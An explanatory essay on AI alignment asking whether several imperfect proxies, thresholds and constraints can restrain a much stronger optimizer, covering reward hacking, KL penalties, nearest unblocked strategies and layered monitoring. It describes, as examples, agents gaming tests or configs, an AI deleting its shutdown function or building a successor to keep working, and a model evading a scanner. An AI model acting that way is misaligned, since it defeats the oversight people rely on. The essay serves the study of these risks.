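# Whether several imperfect objectives and constraints can hold against a much stronger optimizer

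## Proxy objectives and the ways of combining several of them

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that people want but cannot measure directly. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and software teams use automated tests as a proxy for software that works. AI developers rely heavily on proxies because training repeatedly adjusts a system towards whatever scores well, so the score has to be computable. The true objective is what the developers actually want, which includes usefulness, honesty, the absence of side effects and much else that nobody can write out in full or measure.

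A proxy objective can diverge from the goal it stands for. Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes an AI agent that booked someone into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations. A confirmed place in the class is a good proxy for what a gym-goer wants, as long as the agent can get one only in the ordinary ways.

Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once an authority uses them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. AI researchers use two narrower terms. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose, as the gym agent did. Overoptimization is the stage in which the proxy score keeps rising while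 the true objective falls.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It also defined the ideal of an unhackable proxy, one for which raising the expected proxy score never lowers the expected true score. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy (a policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do). For a self-driving car, the base policy might be typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true objective across the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true score than the base policy achieves.

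### A proxy that ranks the worst output first

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a language model can choose among three answers to a prompt. Each answer has a true acceptability, which nobody observes, and a spurious score for a feature that human raters happened to reward but that has no value in itself. The proxy gives acceptability a weight of 0.6 and the spurious score a weight of 0.4.

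| Answer | Probability before optimization | True acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimization, this proxy would pass an audit of typical answers. Answers A and B make up 98% of what the model produces, the proxy ranks them correctly, and its correlation with true acceptability across the model's ordinary output is about 0.88. But the proxy scores C highest, although C is the worst of the three. A system that always gives the top-scoring answer therefore always gives C, and expected acceptability drops from 0.743 to 0.4.

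C was rare to begin with, which is typical of the problem. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that Goodhart's law arises because strong optimization moves a system towards outputs that hardly appeared in the data behind the proxy, where the proxy's scores are least reliable.

### Reward models and the pressure on them

The proxy in Gans's example is a simple version of a reward model. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a model to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. Unit tests and AI judges are used to score answers in other settings. Wang and colleagues point out that all of these methods discard information about the answer, so a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

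An optimizer is any process that searches for strategies that score highly on a given objective. Training and an AI agent's planning are both examples. The simplest optimizer is best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n answers from the model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Optimization pressure is the strength of the search, and in best-of-n sampling, n directly controls it.

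When best-of-n is applied to the three answers above, expected acceptability rises and then falls. It is 0.743 with one draw and peaks at 0.844 at n = 4, because a few draws are usually enough to replace a B with an A but seldom enough to turn up a C. From n = 19 onwards, the selected answer is worse on average than a single draw, and at n = 100 expected acceptability is 0.47. The expected proxy score rises throughout, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement.

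To compare amounts of pressure across settings, researchers usually measure how far the optimized policy has moved from the original one. The standard yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take the outputs of the new policy, and average the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the new policy gives each output and the probability that the old policy gave it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the usual formula is

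KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

and it comes from a short calculation. Rank every possible answer by score on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that an ordinary draw is uniform on that scale. The best of n draws then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The log-ratio of new to old probability is log n + (n − 1) log u, the average of log u under the new density is −1/n, and the formula follows. At n = 1,000 it gives about 5.9 nats. At n = 60,000, the largest search that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran, it gives about 10. Sixty times the sampling buys roughly four more nats.

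Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, which can be far smaller. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. In Gans's example the limit is log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, which is the divergence of a policy that always answers C. The formula is accurate when every individual output is improbable and n is not too large, which is usually the case for long texts.

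Gao and colleagues used this measure to study overoptimization. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true objective. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimized against the small ones while tracking the large one's score. Under best-of-n, that score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks, then returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

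An imperfect proxy does not always produce this kind of decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true objective plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting hard on the proxy then wastes some effort on noise (half of it, if the two have equal variance), but the true objective still rises. Gao and colleagues infer that a curve that turns downwards must involve noise with a different distribution or some other kind of error. In Gans's example, the decline happens because the largest error is attached to one bad answer, which the search finds.

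The common precaution is a KL penalty. Developers train the model to maximize

expected proxy score − λ · KL(new policy ‖ original policy)

where λ sets how much each unit of drift costs. The best policy under this rule multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales. On the three answers, λ = 0.05 raises expected acceptability to 0.86, while the weaker penalty λ = 0.005 lets it sink to 0.55. So the penalty helps if its strength is right, and finding the right strength takes some knowledge of the true objective.

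### Ensembles, thresholds and constraints

Another precaution is a multi-proxy defence, which uses several imperfect checks together so that one catches what another misses. A check here is any single proxy, threshold or constraint that a strategy has to satisfy. These defences come in three forms, which developers can mix. Below, y is a strategy and r is the score that a proxy gives it.

An ensemble has several models score the same output and combines their scores, commonly by the lowest:

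maximize min(r₁(y), r₂(y), …, r_k(y))

The other common rule is to average the scores. Unlike taking the minimum, this lets a very high score from one model make up for a low score from another.

A threshold fixes a level of a proxy that counts as enough, beyond which more earns nothing:

maximize min(r(y), t)

This is meant to remove the incentive to use extreme strategies. If ordinary strategies already reach t, a bizarre strategy that would score a hundred times t has no advantage over them.

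A constraint is a condition that a strategy must meet while some other quantity is maximized:

maximize r(y) subject to c(y) ≤ b

Here c measures something unwanted and b is the most of it that the designers will accept. A close relative of the KL penalty has this form. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) writes the training problem as maximizing the expected proxy score subject to a fixed KL budget.

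All three could apply to a coding agent whose task is to speed up a slow billing report. For the ensemble, three reward models score the quality of the agent's patch, and only the lowest score counts. The threshold is on speed. The report should run in under two seconds, and the agent earns nothing extra for making it faster than that. The constraints are that every existing test must still pass and that the agent may not edit the test files.

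The second constraint forbids rewriting tests, which Wang and colleagues list among the known hacks of coding agents. The agent could also make the report almost instant by storing yesterday's totals and returning those. The threshold removes most of the incentive to do this, since a sensible database index would get the report under two seconds anyway. If even one of the three reward models gives the stale data a lower score, the minimum also falls.

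Some bad strategies still get through. The agent might leave the test files alone but change the configuration file that decides which tests run. This would be a nearest unblocked strategy, the one most like a forbidden strategy among those the prohibition does not cover. Or the patch might mishandle a rare kind of refund that no test exercises and that all three reward models overlook because they learned from the same human comparisons. This would be an example of correlated failure, the tendency of different checks to miss the same bad strategies.

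Gans's three answers show how much correlation between reward models matters. If a second reward model agrees with the first on A and B but gives C a score of 0.28, because it did not learn the raters' bias toward the spurious feature, then C scores 0.28 under the minimum rule and A wins. C cannot be selected however many answers are sampled, as long as at least one of them is an A. If the second model learned the same bias and also gives C 0.64, the ensemble selects exactly what the single proxy selected, even though it still combines two models.

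### Two senses of "stronger"

The question is harder when the optimizer is far stronger than the people who wrote the checks, and "stronger" can mean two different things.

Stronger optimization can mean more search against the same checks, such as more samples, longer training, or an agent that tries ten thousand patches where a programmer would try five. More search raises the chance of finding a rare strategy. A bad strategy that turns up in 2% of draws has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 150 draws. One that turns up once in a million draws needs about three million for the same chance, which is only about 14 nats of KL divergence by the best-of-n formula. The designers may know that such a strategy exists and have counted on nobody finding it.

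Being a stronger optimizer can also mean knowing of strategies that the designers never considered. *Advanced agent properties*, an article on Arbital, a wiki with many articles on AI alignment, distinguishes a milder degree, in which an AI does things people did not think of, from a more severe one, in which people might not recognize the AI's solution even if they heard it in advance. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. That person would understand running river water over the walls but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because seeing why it works takes physics that nobody yet had. The same article notes that greater skill need not bring any surprise in a small enough domain. For example, a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

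KL tracks the first sense, more search, tolerably well as long as the search method stays the same. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods, because reinforcement learning (training by repeated trial and reward) used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. They also point out that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Aiming well takes knowledge, so KL is a poor guide to the second sense, more knowledge. The checks have a similar gap, because a designer can run the search at smaller scale to see which checks fail first but has no list of unknown strategies to test them against.

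### The dispute

Everyone in this argument accepts that a single proxy goes wrong under enough optimization pressure, but they disagree about what happens when there are several. Defenders hold that several imperfect checks are adequate in practice. In *Chaining the evil genie*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2022) argues that each constraint makes a harmful strategy harder to carry out, and that the checks can leave some loopholes open as long as exploiting them is harder than doing the job properly. Critics hold that a capable optimizer will satisfy all the checks and still do harm. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when one bad strategy is blocked, a search tends to settle on a similar one that is still allowed, and that this happens again each time the search's range of options grows.

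A third position would leave the checks roughly as they are and limit the optimizer. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group working on AI risk, proposed the best-known version, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as ranking actions by expected score and picking one at random from the top few percent of a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It never searches for the single highest-scoring action, which in Gans's case was answer C.

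## The case that several imperfect checks are enough in practice

Defenders agree that any list of checks will have gaps, but they argue that a gap doesn't have to end in disaster, even when the optimizer is good at finding gaps. They give four main reasons.

### Loopholes that cost more than the job

titotal argues that finding a flaw in each goal proposed for a powerful AI does not show that no goal is safe. In a typical exchange, someone proposes making paperclips without displeasing anybody, and a critic points out that the AI could drug everyone into contentment. The proposer forbids injections, the critic suggests knockout gas, and after a few rounds the audience gives up on finding a safe goal. According to titotal, their conclusion also requires the "unbeatability hypothesis", that the chance of a successful AI takeover stays above some high level however many constraints people add.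 If each round instead lowers the chance, say from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, the exchange is a kind of debugging, and it makes sense to continue.

titotal expects the chance to fall because constraints make tasks harder. Someone who trained could probably finish a marathon, but not in under two hours on broken legs. Suppose an AI needs capability X to take over the world when it has no constraints, and a higher capability Y to do so within them. People can push Y up by adding constraints. titotal expects the first AIs with general human-level abilities to fall short of Y, because weaker systems are easier to build than stronger ones.

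An AI strong enough to attempt a takeover would also need a reason to attempt one. Suppose the ordinary plan earns a score of H, a successful takeover earns V, and a failed one earns nothing because people switch the system off. An AI that maximizes its expected score then attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than H/V. If every paperclip adds to the score, V is limited only by the matter in the universe, so almost any chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. If paperclips beyond the first million earn nothing, and the factory makes 950,000 on average by ordinary means, the chance of success has to be above 95%. titotal estimates that even a generous cap of a trillion paperclips lowers the expected payoff of a takeover by about fifty orders of magnitude. The owners lose nothing from this cap, since more paperclips than that would flood the market.

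An AI with a capped goal could still seize power to secure the last few percent of its chance of reaching the cap. titotal suggests asking for a set probability of success instead of the highest possible one, and adding other kinds of constraints. A deadline stops an AI from waiting twenty years to act. A death counter makes every reward conditional on the AI having caused no deaths, and saving lives cannot bring the count back down. Even if each of seven billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of dying by accident while an AI subdued them, the chance that nobody died would be about 0.1%.

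titotal's sample goal combines these ideas: build at most a million paperclips for under $10,000 within a year, without causing any death or shortening any group's lives by more than ten years. Hiding for decades to gather strength would miss the deadline. Self-replicating machines that keep running after the deadline would kill people. An AI might conceivably put everyone into harmless suspended animation, but it would have no reason to keep them there once the year was up.

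A commenter on the essay objected that constraints tend to fail together because the same people thought of them. If attackers have a 50% chance of getting through a wall of red bricks, adding a second wall of blue bricks does not cut that chance to 25%. titotal answered that some constraints hold whatever method is used, since no army could conquer medieval France in one second. That is fair, but another commenter pointed out that an AI that considers only the next minute is no use for long-term planning. titotal falls back on a looser limit, perhaps a hundred years, which still reduces what the AI would gain from a takeover but does very little to make a takeover harder.

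The argument also assumes that the AI pursues the goal its designers wrote down. titotal concedes that an AI might tamper with the clock that its deadline depends on, and some other defenders doubt that trained models pursue their reward at all.

### Scores with diminishing returns

Another defence is to change how an AI combines its objectives. If it simply adds or averages them, a large gain on one can make up for a serious loss on another. Peter Vamplew and colleagues proposed using thresholds instead. Their agent first brings a safety objective, such as leaving its surroundings intact, up to a set level, and only then pursues its task as far as it can.

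Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, replaced the step with a smooth curve. They wanted a method for cases in which nobody knows the right threshold in advance, and they thought that a gradual loss of interest might fit human values better than a sudden one. The most successful of their curves, which they call SFELLA, converts each objective's score x as follows, where zero is the score for doing nothing:

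f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) if x ≤ 0

The agent then adds up the converted scores. Gains count for less as they grow, while losses count for more. The coding agent's choice between a database index and yesterday's stored totals shows the effect.

| Patch | Speed | Accuracy | Plain sum | Sum with speed capped at 2 | Sum after applying f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
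| Stored totals | 12 | −3 | 9 | −1 | −16.5 |

The stored totals win under the plain sum but lose under both of the other rules. Under f, once speed has reached 2, an extra point of speed adds only about a third of a point to the total, while raising accuracy from −3 adds to the total at a rate of about 20 points per point regained. The stored totals would need a speed score of more than a billion to win under f.

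Some objectives have a target value, such as a comfortable room temperature. For these, Smith and colleagues describe a squared penalty on any deviation from the target, so that too much is penalized as much as too little. They suggest that such rules may reduce the effects of Goodhart's law, because no single measure comes under too much pressure if no objective can dominate and the measures are "somewhat uncorrelated".

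Their experiments used four small grid worlds. In one, an agent delivers bottles along a corridor and can carry two at a time, but it may then drop and break one, which loses 50 points. After 5,000 rounds of training, the best new rule and Vamplew's thresholds performed almost equally well. They differed more in the mistakes made during training, when SFELLA averaged 5.57 in the bottle world and the thresholds averaged 2.55. When the experimenters multiplied the task reward by 100, SFELLA still averaged 5.38. When they multiplied the safety reward by 100, it fell to −4.33, below the thresholds' −0.21. The protection therefore depends on putting the objectives on sensible scales. The designers of these worlds had also already measured every harm that counted.

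Adding objectives can also leave an agent unable to act. If each of thirty objectives independently had a 10% chance of giving an ordinary action a low score, only about 4% of actions would pass all thirty. An agent that judged each action by its lowest score would then usually do nothing. Smith and colleagues propose that the agent ask a human for help when its cautious rule vetoes an action that a plain sum of the scores would have chosen and it has no other usable plan.

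Averaging several proxies might help in a different way. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the goal can still rise under hard selection when errors are normally distributed, even if the errors depend on the goal. They also construct a case where the goal sinks towards its minimum because the error is heavy-tailed (extreme values are fairly common) and tends to be largest where the goal is small. They write that using several proxies "might be key" to easing Goodhart's law, since combining them reduces variance, but they leave the design of such a combination to future work.

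Averaging would help less against heavy-tailed errors than against ordinary noise. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x falls off as 1/x³. If four such errors are independent, their average is about one-sixteenth as likely as a single error to exceed any given extreme value. But the chance still falls off as 1/x³, so a strong enough search will find the extremes. Capping each proxy before averaging works better, because no error, however large, can then raise a score above the cap.

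Critics answer that caps and curves don't penalize harms that no objective measures. For example, a patch that deleted the company's audit log but scored 2 for speed and 1 for accuracy would tie with the database index.

### Concepts made of many weak constraints

Thresholds and curves work only if someone names the objectives. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued in the mid-2010s that an AI could avoid this limitation if its concepts consisted of very many weak constraints. Each weak constraint is a small piece of evidence about whether a concept applies, and none is decisive alone. The system looks for the interpretation that best fits all of them together, a process Loosemore called swarm relaxation. Loosemore's model for this was an early program that recognized printed words using many weak connections instead of step-by-step rules. Loosemore said it did better than any previous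 rule-based program.

One test case was psychological manipulation by an AI that may offer people choices but may not force them to do anything. This rule seems to allow manipulation, because an AI can manipulate people with text alone, so a designer who relied on rules would have to remember to forbid it. Loosemore argued that nobody would need to, because the concept of manipulation involves intentional deception, which is linked to harm, which is linked to unfriendliness. A system that had learned these links would class manipulation with force even if nobody had thought of the case.

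The same reasoning applies to messages that mislead without a false statement. A sales pitch might bury the cost and play on the reader's fears. A ban on false statements would allow it, but a concept with hundreds of cues would still have many that applied, including the fact that the pitch would fail if the reader noticed these tactics. Loosemore thought the dangerous designs were those that depended on one strong rule, such as "find a plan that people say they understand once they have heard it explained". An AI could satisfy that rule with a misleading explanation. With many weak constraints, that explanation would conflict with a vast number of other things the system had learned about honesty and harm.

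Loosemore argued that a few faulty constraints would make almost no difference, just as a small enough group of molecules has almost no effect on a gas as a whole. He accepted that such a system comes with no mathematical guarantee, and proposed that developers develop it from an immature state while watching for any drift in its motives.

A researcher on the other side of the debate agreed that many constraints would have to go wrong at once, but had little confidence that their errors were independent. A strong search can also push many cues slightly in the same direction. Lowering each of a thousand cues by 0.05 lowers their total by 50, though no single cue changes much. Image classifiers fail in much the same way when an attacker alters every pixel by an amount too small to see.

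### Layers of protection

Engineers in other fields routinely build safe systems out of parts that can fail. A nuclear reactor has several barriers between its fuel and the outside world, and none of them has to be perfect. Engineers call this defence in depth, and AI developers have adopted both the term and the approach.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind accepts that good training and oversight could be enough in principle, but expects "some holes" in practice. It therefore plans for possible misalignment and treats the model much like an employee who might be working against the company. The measures include controlling what the model can access, keeping logs, looking for unusual behaviour and running the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what its actions can affect. Google DeepMind expects it can restrict an AI system's permissions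 more finely than a person's, because the system usually has a narrower job.

Google DeepMind also wants AI systems to monitor other AI systems in stages. A monitor that uses little compute checks every action and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable monitor that uses more. If the first monitor checks a million actions a day and passes on 1%, the second has only 10,000 to check. However, the second monitor never checks actions that the first classifies as harmless, so if the first fails to pass on 20% of the bad actions, the two together miss at least 20%, however good the second is.

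OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) names four kinds of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The company applies them in three stages. During research, it contains models in sandboxes. When its staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. After public release, it also has to guard against misuse by customers. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically halts a job if monitoring detects that the model has gone online. Staff can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

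Defenders can fairly say that the variety of the layers matters more than their number. Combining a reward model with a block on internet access is a better defence than using three reward models trained on the same data. The block doesn't depend on judging whether an output is good, so it need not share a reward model's blind spots.

The comparison with reactors has a weakness, though, because a capable AI might plan a route through the barriers, unlike corrosion. OpenAI has described a model that got around a scanner through steps that could each look acceptable. The company then paused internal use and rebuilt its safeguards in layers, with monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

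### What "adequate" means

A claim that a set of checks is enough is incomplete unless it specifies the harm to be prevented, a probability, and the strength of the system being checked. Defenders of such claims differ on all three.

titotal's harm is the death or subjugation of humanity, and the essay concedes that a constrained AI could still kill many people by accident. Companies plan for smaller disasters as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines them, and systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the level as more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

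A coding agent that cheats on its tests every day does nothing on that scale, so defenders can accept that reward hacking is common without giving up their claim. But they then have to explain why checks that miss small failures would stop large ones. titotal argues that taking over the world involves many steps that ordinary work does not, such as disabling armies, and that designers can aim constraints at those steps without getting in the way of an AI that makes paperclips. This is plausible for a takeover by force, but weaker for harms that build up through ordinary-looking work, such as a hidden flaw in software that a hospital relies on.

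titotal calls the probability a "very small percentage" but gives no figure. Aviation regulators commonly ask that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A similar rate per task would be less reassuring for a widely used AI. If the AI did a million tasks a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 31%.

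Developers do not yet have the evidence to support numbers like these. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI treats that as a goal to work towards. It acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

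The dispute with the critics depends most on how strong the system is. titotal's conclusion applies to early systems whose capability is below Y, and the essay gives no way to measure Y. OpenAI has proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before building anything stronger (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the threshold or what would count as passing.

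OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity may track general ability quite well, but defenders specifically need to know whether a system can find a harmful strategy that its designers never considered and that passes every check.

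## The case that a capable optimizer finds what every check misses

titotal treats a long run of fixes and newly found loopholes as debugging, which makes an AI safer with every round. Critics think the rounds never end, because a more capable AI can consider strategies that it could not have thought of when the designers wrote the last fix.

### How a blocked strategy comes back

Arbital illustrates the argument with an AI that ranks strategies by some criterion. The AI chooses a strategy X that its designers find unacceptable, so they add a penalty P that they believe covers everything wrong with X. The AI then picks the best strategy that doesn't trigger P. X ranked highest because of certain features, and a strategy that shares most of them is likely to score almost as well. The new choice is therefore often a strategy X′ that differs from X just enough to avoid P. A larger penalty doesn't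 help, because X′ doesn't trigger it.

The problem may take a while to reappear. On round i the AI has a utility function Uᵢ, a rule that scores outcomes, and the designers replace it with

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ

The best strategy the AI can initially think of under Uᵢ₊₁ may be acceptable. As the AI becomes more capable, it can think of more strategies. If these include a harmful variant of the penalized strategy that avoids the penalty Pᵢ and scores higher than the acceptable one, the AI switches to it, and the designers need another penalty.

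Arbital's main example is an AI whose goal is to produce human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it learns more about the world, it starts to make other plans, and the programmers notice each one in time to respond.

| The AI's plan | The programmers' response |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Penalize giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Penalize every drug on the official list of prohibited drugs |
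| Invent a new drug that is not on the list | Penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine that gives people heroin | Extend the penalty to machines |
| Pay humans to give people heroin | Penalize all involuntary use of happiness drugs, with an exception for psychiatric hospitals |
| Run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | Penalize AIs that persuade people to use drugs |

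After the sixth penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with it. It keeps improving until it can stop anyone from editing it. Then it finds a strategy that none of the six penalties covers: altering people's brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

The story assumes a lot in the programmers' favor. They manage to give the AI a goal about happiness, they can see its plans, and it lets them edit its goals six times. Arbital accepts that the story could end harmlessly if the AI kept checking new kinds of plans with its users and accepting corrections, but warns against relying on that.

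In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep part of its tonnage behind the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front, which the rules allowed but human players had done only in desperation. The organizers then made the swap slower. By Lenat's account, their changes created more loopholes than they removed, and one new design had a damaged ship sink itself so it would not slow the fleet.

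### The conditions it needs

Arbital gives three preconditions, and the argument is much weaker if any of them fails.

One premise of this case is that the AI searches for whatever achieves its goal. If it cannot reach the goal one way, it looks for another. A system that acted purely from habit would have no reason to replace a forbidden action with an equivalent one.

The domain also has to be rich, with too many relevant alternatives for anyone to be sure of having described them all. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because designers who want a player that avoids the centre square can check that none of the other eight works like the centre. Nobody can check every chemical or trick that might work like heroin.

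Finally, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value. Chess has far too many positions to search exhaustively, but a chess program has an exact definition of checkmate, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of a win. Arbital contrasts this with an imaginary early program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that move, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge instead.

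The billing-report agent from earlier meets all three conditions. It searches for patches that score well, there are countless possible patches, and nobody has written down everything that makes a patch good.

It also makes little difference whether the designers write the constraint or the AI learns it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that has learned two goals, to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can invent many different ways to make money, some of the most profitable ones will probably meet its standard of honesty but not ours.

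In a comment on Arbital's article, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed with the reasoning but doubted that it described anything people would build. A system that maximizes some quantity apart from a few penalized exceptions looked "totally doomed", so Christiano expected sensible developers to be working on other designs, such as AIs that take the actions a person would approve of. Arbital's side predicted in reply that these designs would also turn out to search for the best option across a rich domain once someone worked out the details. Neither side could settle this at the time.

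### Why more checks leave it standing

A defender might grant all this for a single penalty and still expect many checks to do better. Combining k checks gives the optimizer this problem:

maximize U(y) subject to c₁(y) ≤ b₁, …, c_k(y) ≤ b_k

An optimizer facing many checks is still searching for the best point in one region, where every check passes. An ensemble that takes the lowest score works the same way, since a strategy scores at least s only if every model gives it at least s. For this argument, then, a long list of checks is equivalent to one detailed penalty.

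Adding checks lets fewer harmful plans through, but the number of possible plans can grow just as fast. Suppose that 1,000 harmful plans would outscore the ordinary one, and that each check independently catches 90% of them. Three checks miss one on average, and six leave about a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing any. But an AI that chooses among ten actions at each step has a million possible six-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans. If the harmful plans multiply in proportion, from 1,000 to a billion, the same six checks miss about a thousand of them, and the optimizer needs to find only one. Getting back to a one-in-a-thousand chance would take six more checks that each catch 90% of harmful plans and are independent of all the others.

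The optimizer also has no reason to leave a safety margin. A sales agent that is allowed to cause complaints from up to 1% of customers will use the whole 1% if each extra complaint comes with extra revenue. When the objective and constraints are all linear and a best strategy exists, one normally lies at a corner of the allowed region, where several constraints are exactly at their limits. So if the designers set a limit slightly too high, the optimizer tends to use the excess.

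The checks reflect what their designers thought of. If the designers anticipated 99% of the harmful strategies and the checks catch all of those, the only harmful strategies left are the 1% they never considered. Human reviewers from the same team would probably have trouble spotting these too. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares this with computer security, where designers have to assume that an intelligent attacker will look for any flaw. In AI safety, the system looking for flaws may be smarter than the people who built the defence.

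titotal's limits that hold whatever the method, such as a very short deadline, survive this reasoning, because no neighbour gets past them. Thresholds also hold up better than prohibitions, since they weaken the motive to search at all. The critics' argument is strongest against checks that pick out bad strategies by description, as most tests, reward models and monitors do.

### Patch resistance

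Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls problems of this kind patch-resistant. Someone who uses the term expects most simple solutions to fail and the problem to reappear somewhere else, but the term doesn't mean that the problem is unsolvable.

Sometimes the problem returns because the unwanted behaviour is useful for almost any goal. Avoiding shutdown is one such behaviour, since an AI that is switched off can't pursue its goal. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function and a self-modifying AI deletes it. They penalize deleting or disabling the function, so the AI adds code to restart itself after shutdown. They then penalize running after a shutdown, so the AI builds a second system to carry on its work while it is off.

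In other cases the designers substitute a simple concept for a complicated one. An AI that aims to make people smile proposes pinning their mouths into smiles with metal pins. If the programmers redefine the goal as pleasure, it proposes heroin. If they then exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that flood the brain with natural opiates. Arbital argues that human values have many independent parts, so correcting one part of a simple definition does not fix the others.

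The article draws a parallel with older AI research. A burglar alarm usually indicates a burglar, unless a recent earthquake could have set it off. Researchers who tried to express this in formal logic had to keep adding special cases. Bayesian networks don't need them, because they represent the causes and their probabilities directly. Arbital takes this to suggest that a method that needs endless patching doesn't fit the problem. The history is also somewhat encouraging, since researchers did find a method that fitted.

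Arbital also predicts that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. Commercial pressure makes this worse, because a patch that works today is enough to ship a product.

### What the law can teach

Human behaviour gives the argument some support. When governments ban a profitable practice, businesses often move to the nearest legal one. Drug law has developed much like the happiness example. Chemists made legal drugs by slightly altering banned molecules, and in 1986 the United States responded with the Federal Analogue Act, which covers substances "substantially similar" to the most tightly controlled drugs. The act applies only to substances intended for human consumption, so sellers labelled their products as unfit for consumption.

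Arbital itself says that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for algorithms. Many people follow the spirit of a law out of conscience or concern for their reputation, and a judge can look past a dishonest label. Lawmakers also face opponents of roughly their own intelligence. Some of these differences make law look more effective than checks on an AI would be, but judges also show that a rule needn't be applied literally.

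*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) puts language models in simulated settings where they can exploit loopholes in rules. Each setting assigns points to good and bad outcomes, and the experimenters varied the penalties from zero to twenty times their normal size. They also tried three changes to training, including one that kept the model close to its original behaviour. Like the changes in penalties, these made only a marginal difference to how the models optimized. This fits the idea that a larger penalty does little to stop a strategy that avoids the penalty.

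### Learning from the patches

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, suggested that the AI should learn from its patches as well as obey them. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. Armstrong proposed giving the robot the whole list of prohibitions and having it work out what the owners wanted to prevent. The robot has to do some generalizing anyway, because even a rule about white vases must apply in every room and under every kind of light.

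Armstrong hoped that a varied enough set of patches would let an AI infer quite different prohibitions, such as one against imprisoning small children. It remained an open question whether any practical number of patches would be enough, and the AI might also learn to manipulate the person issuing them.

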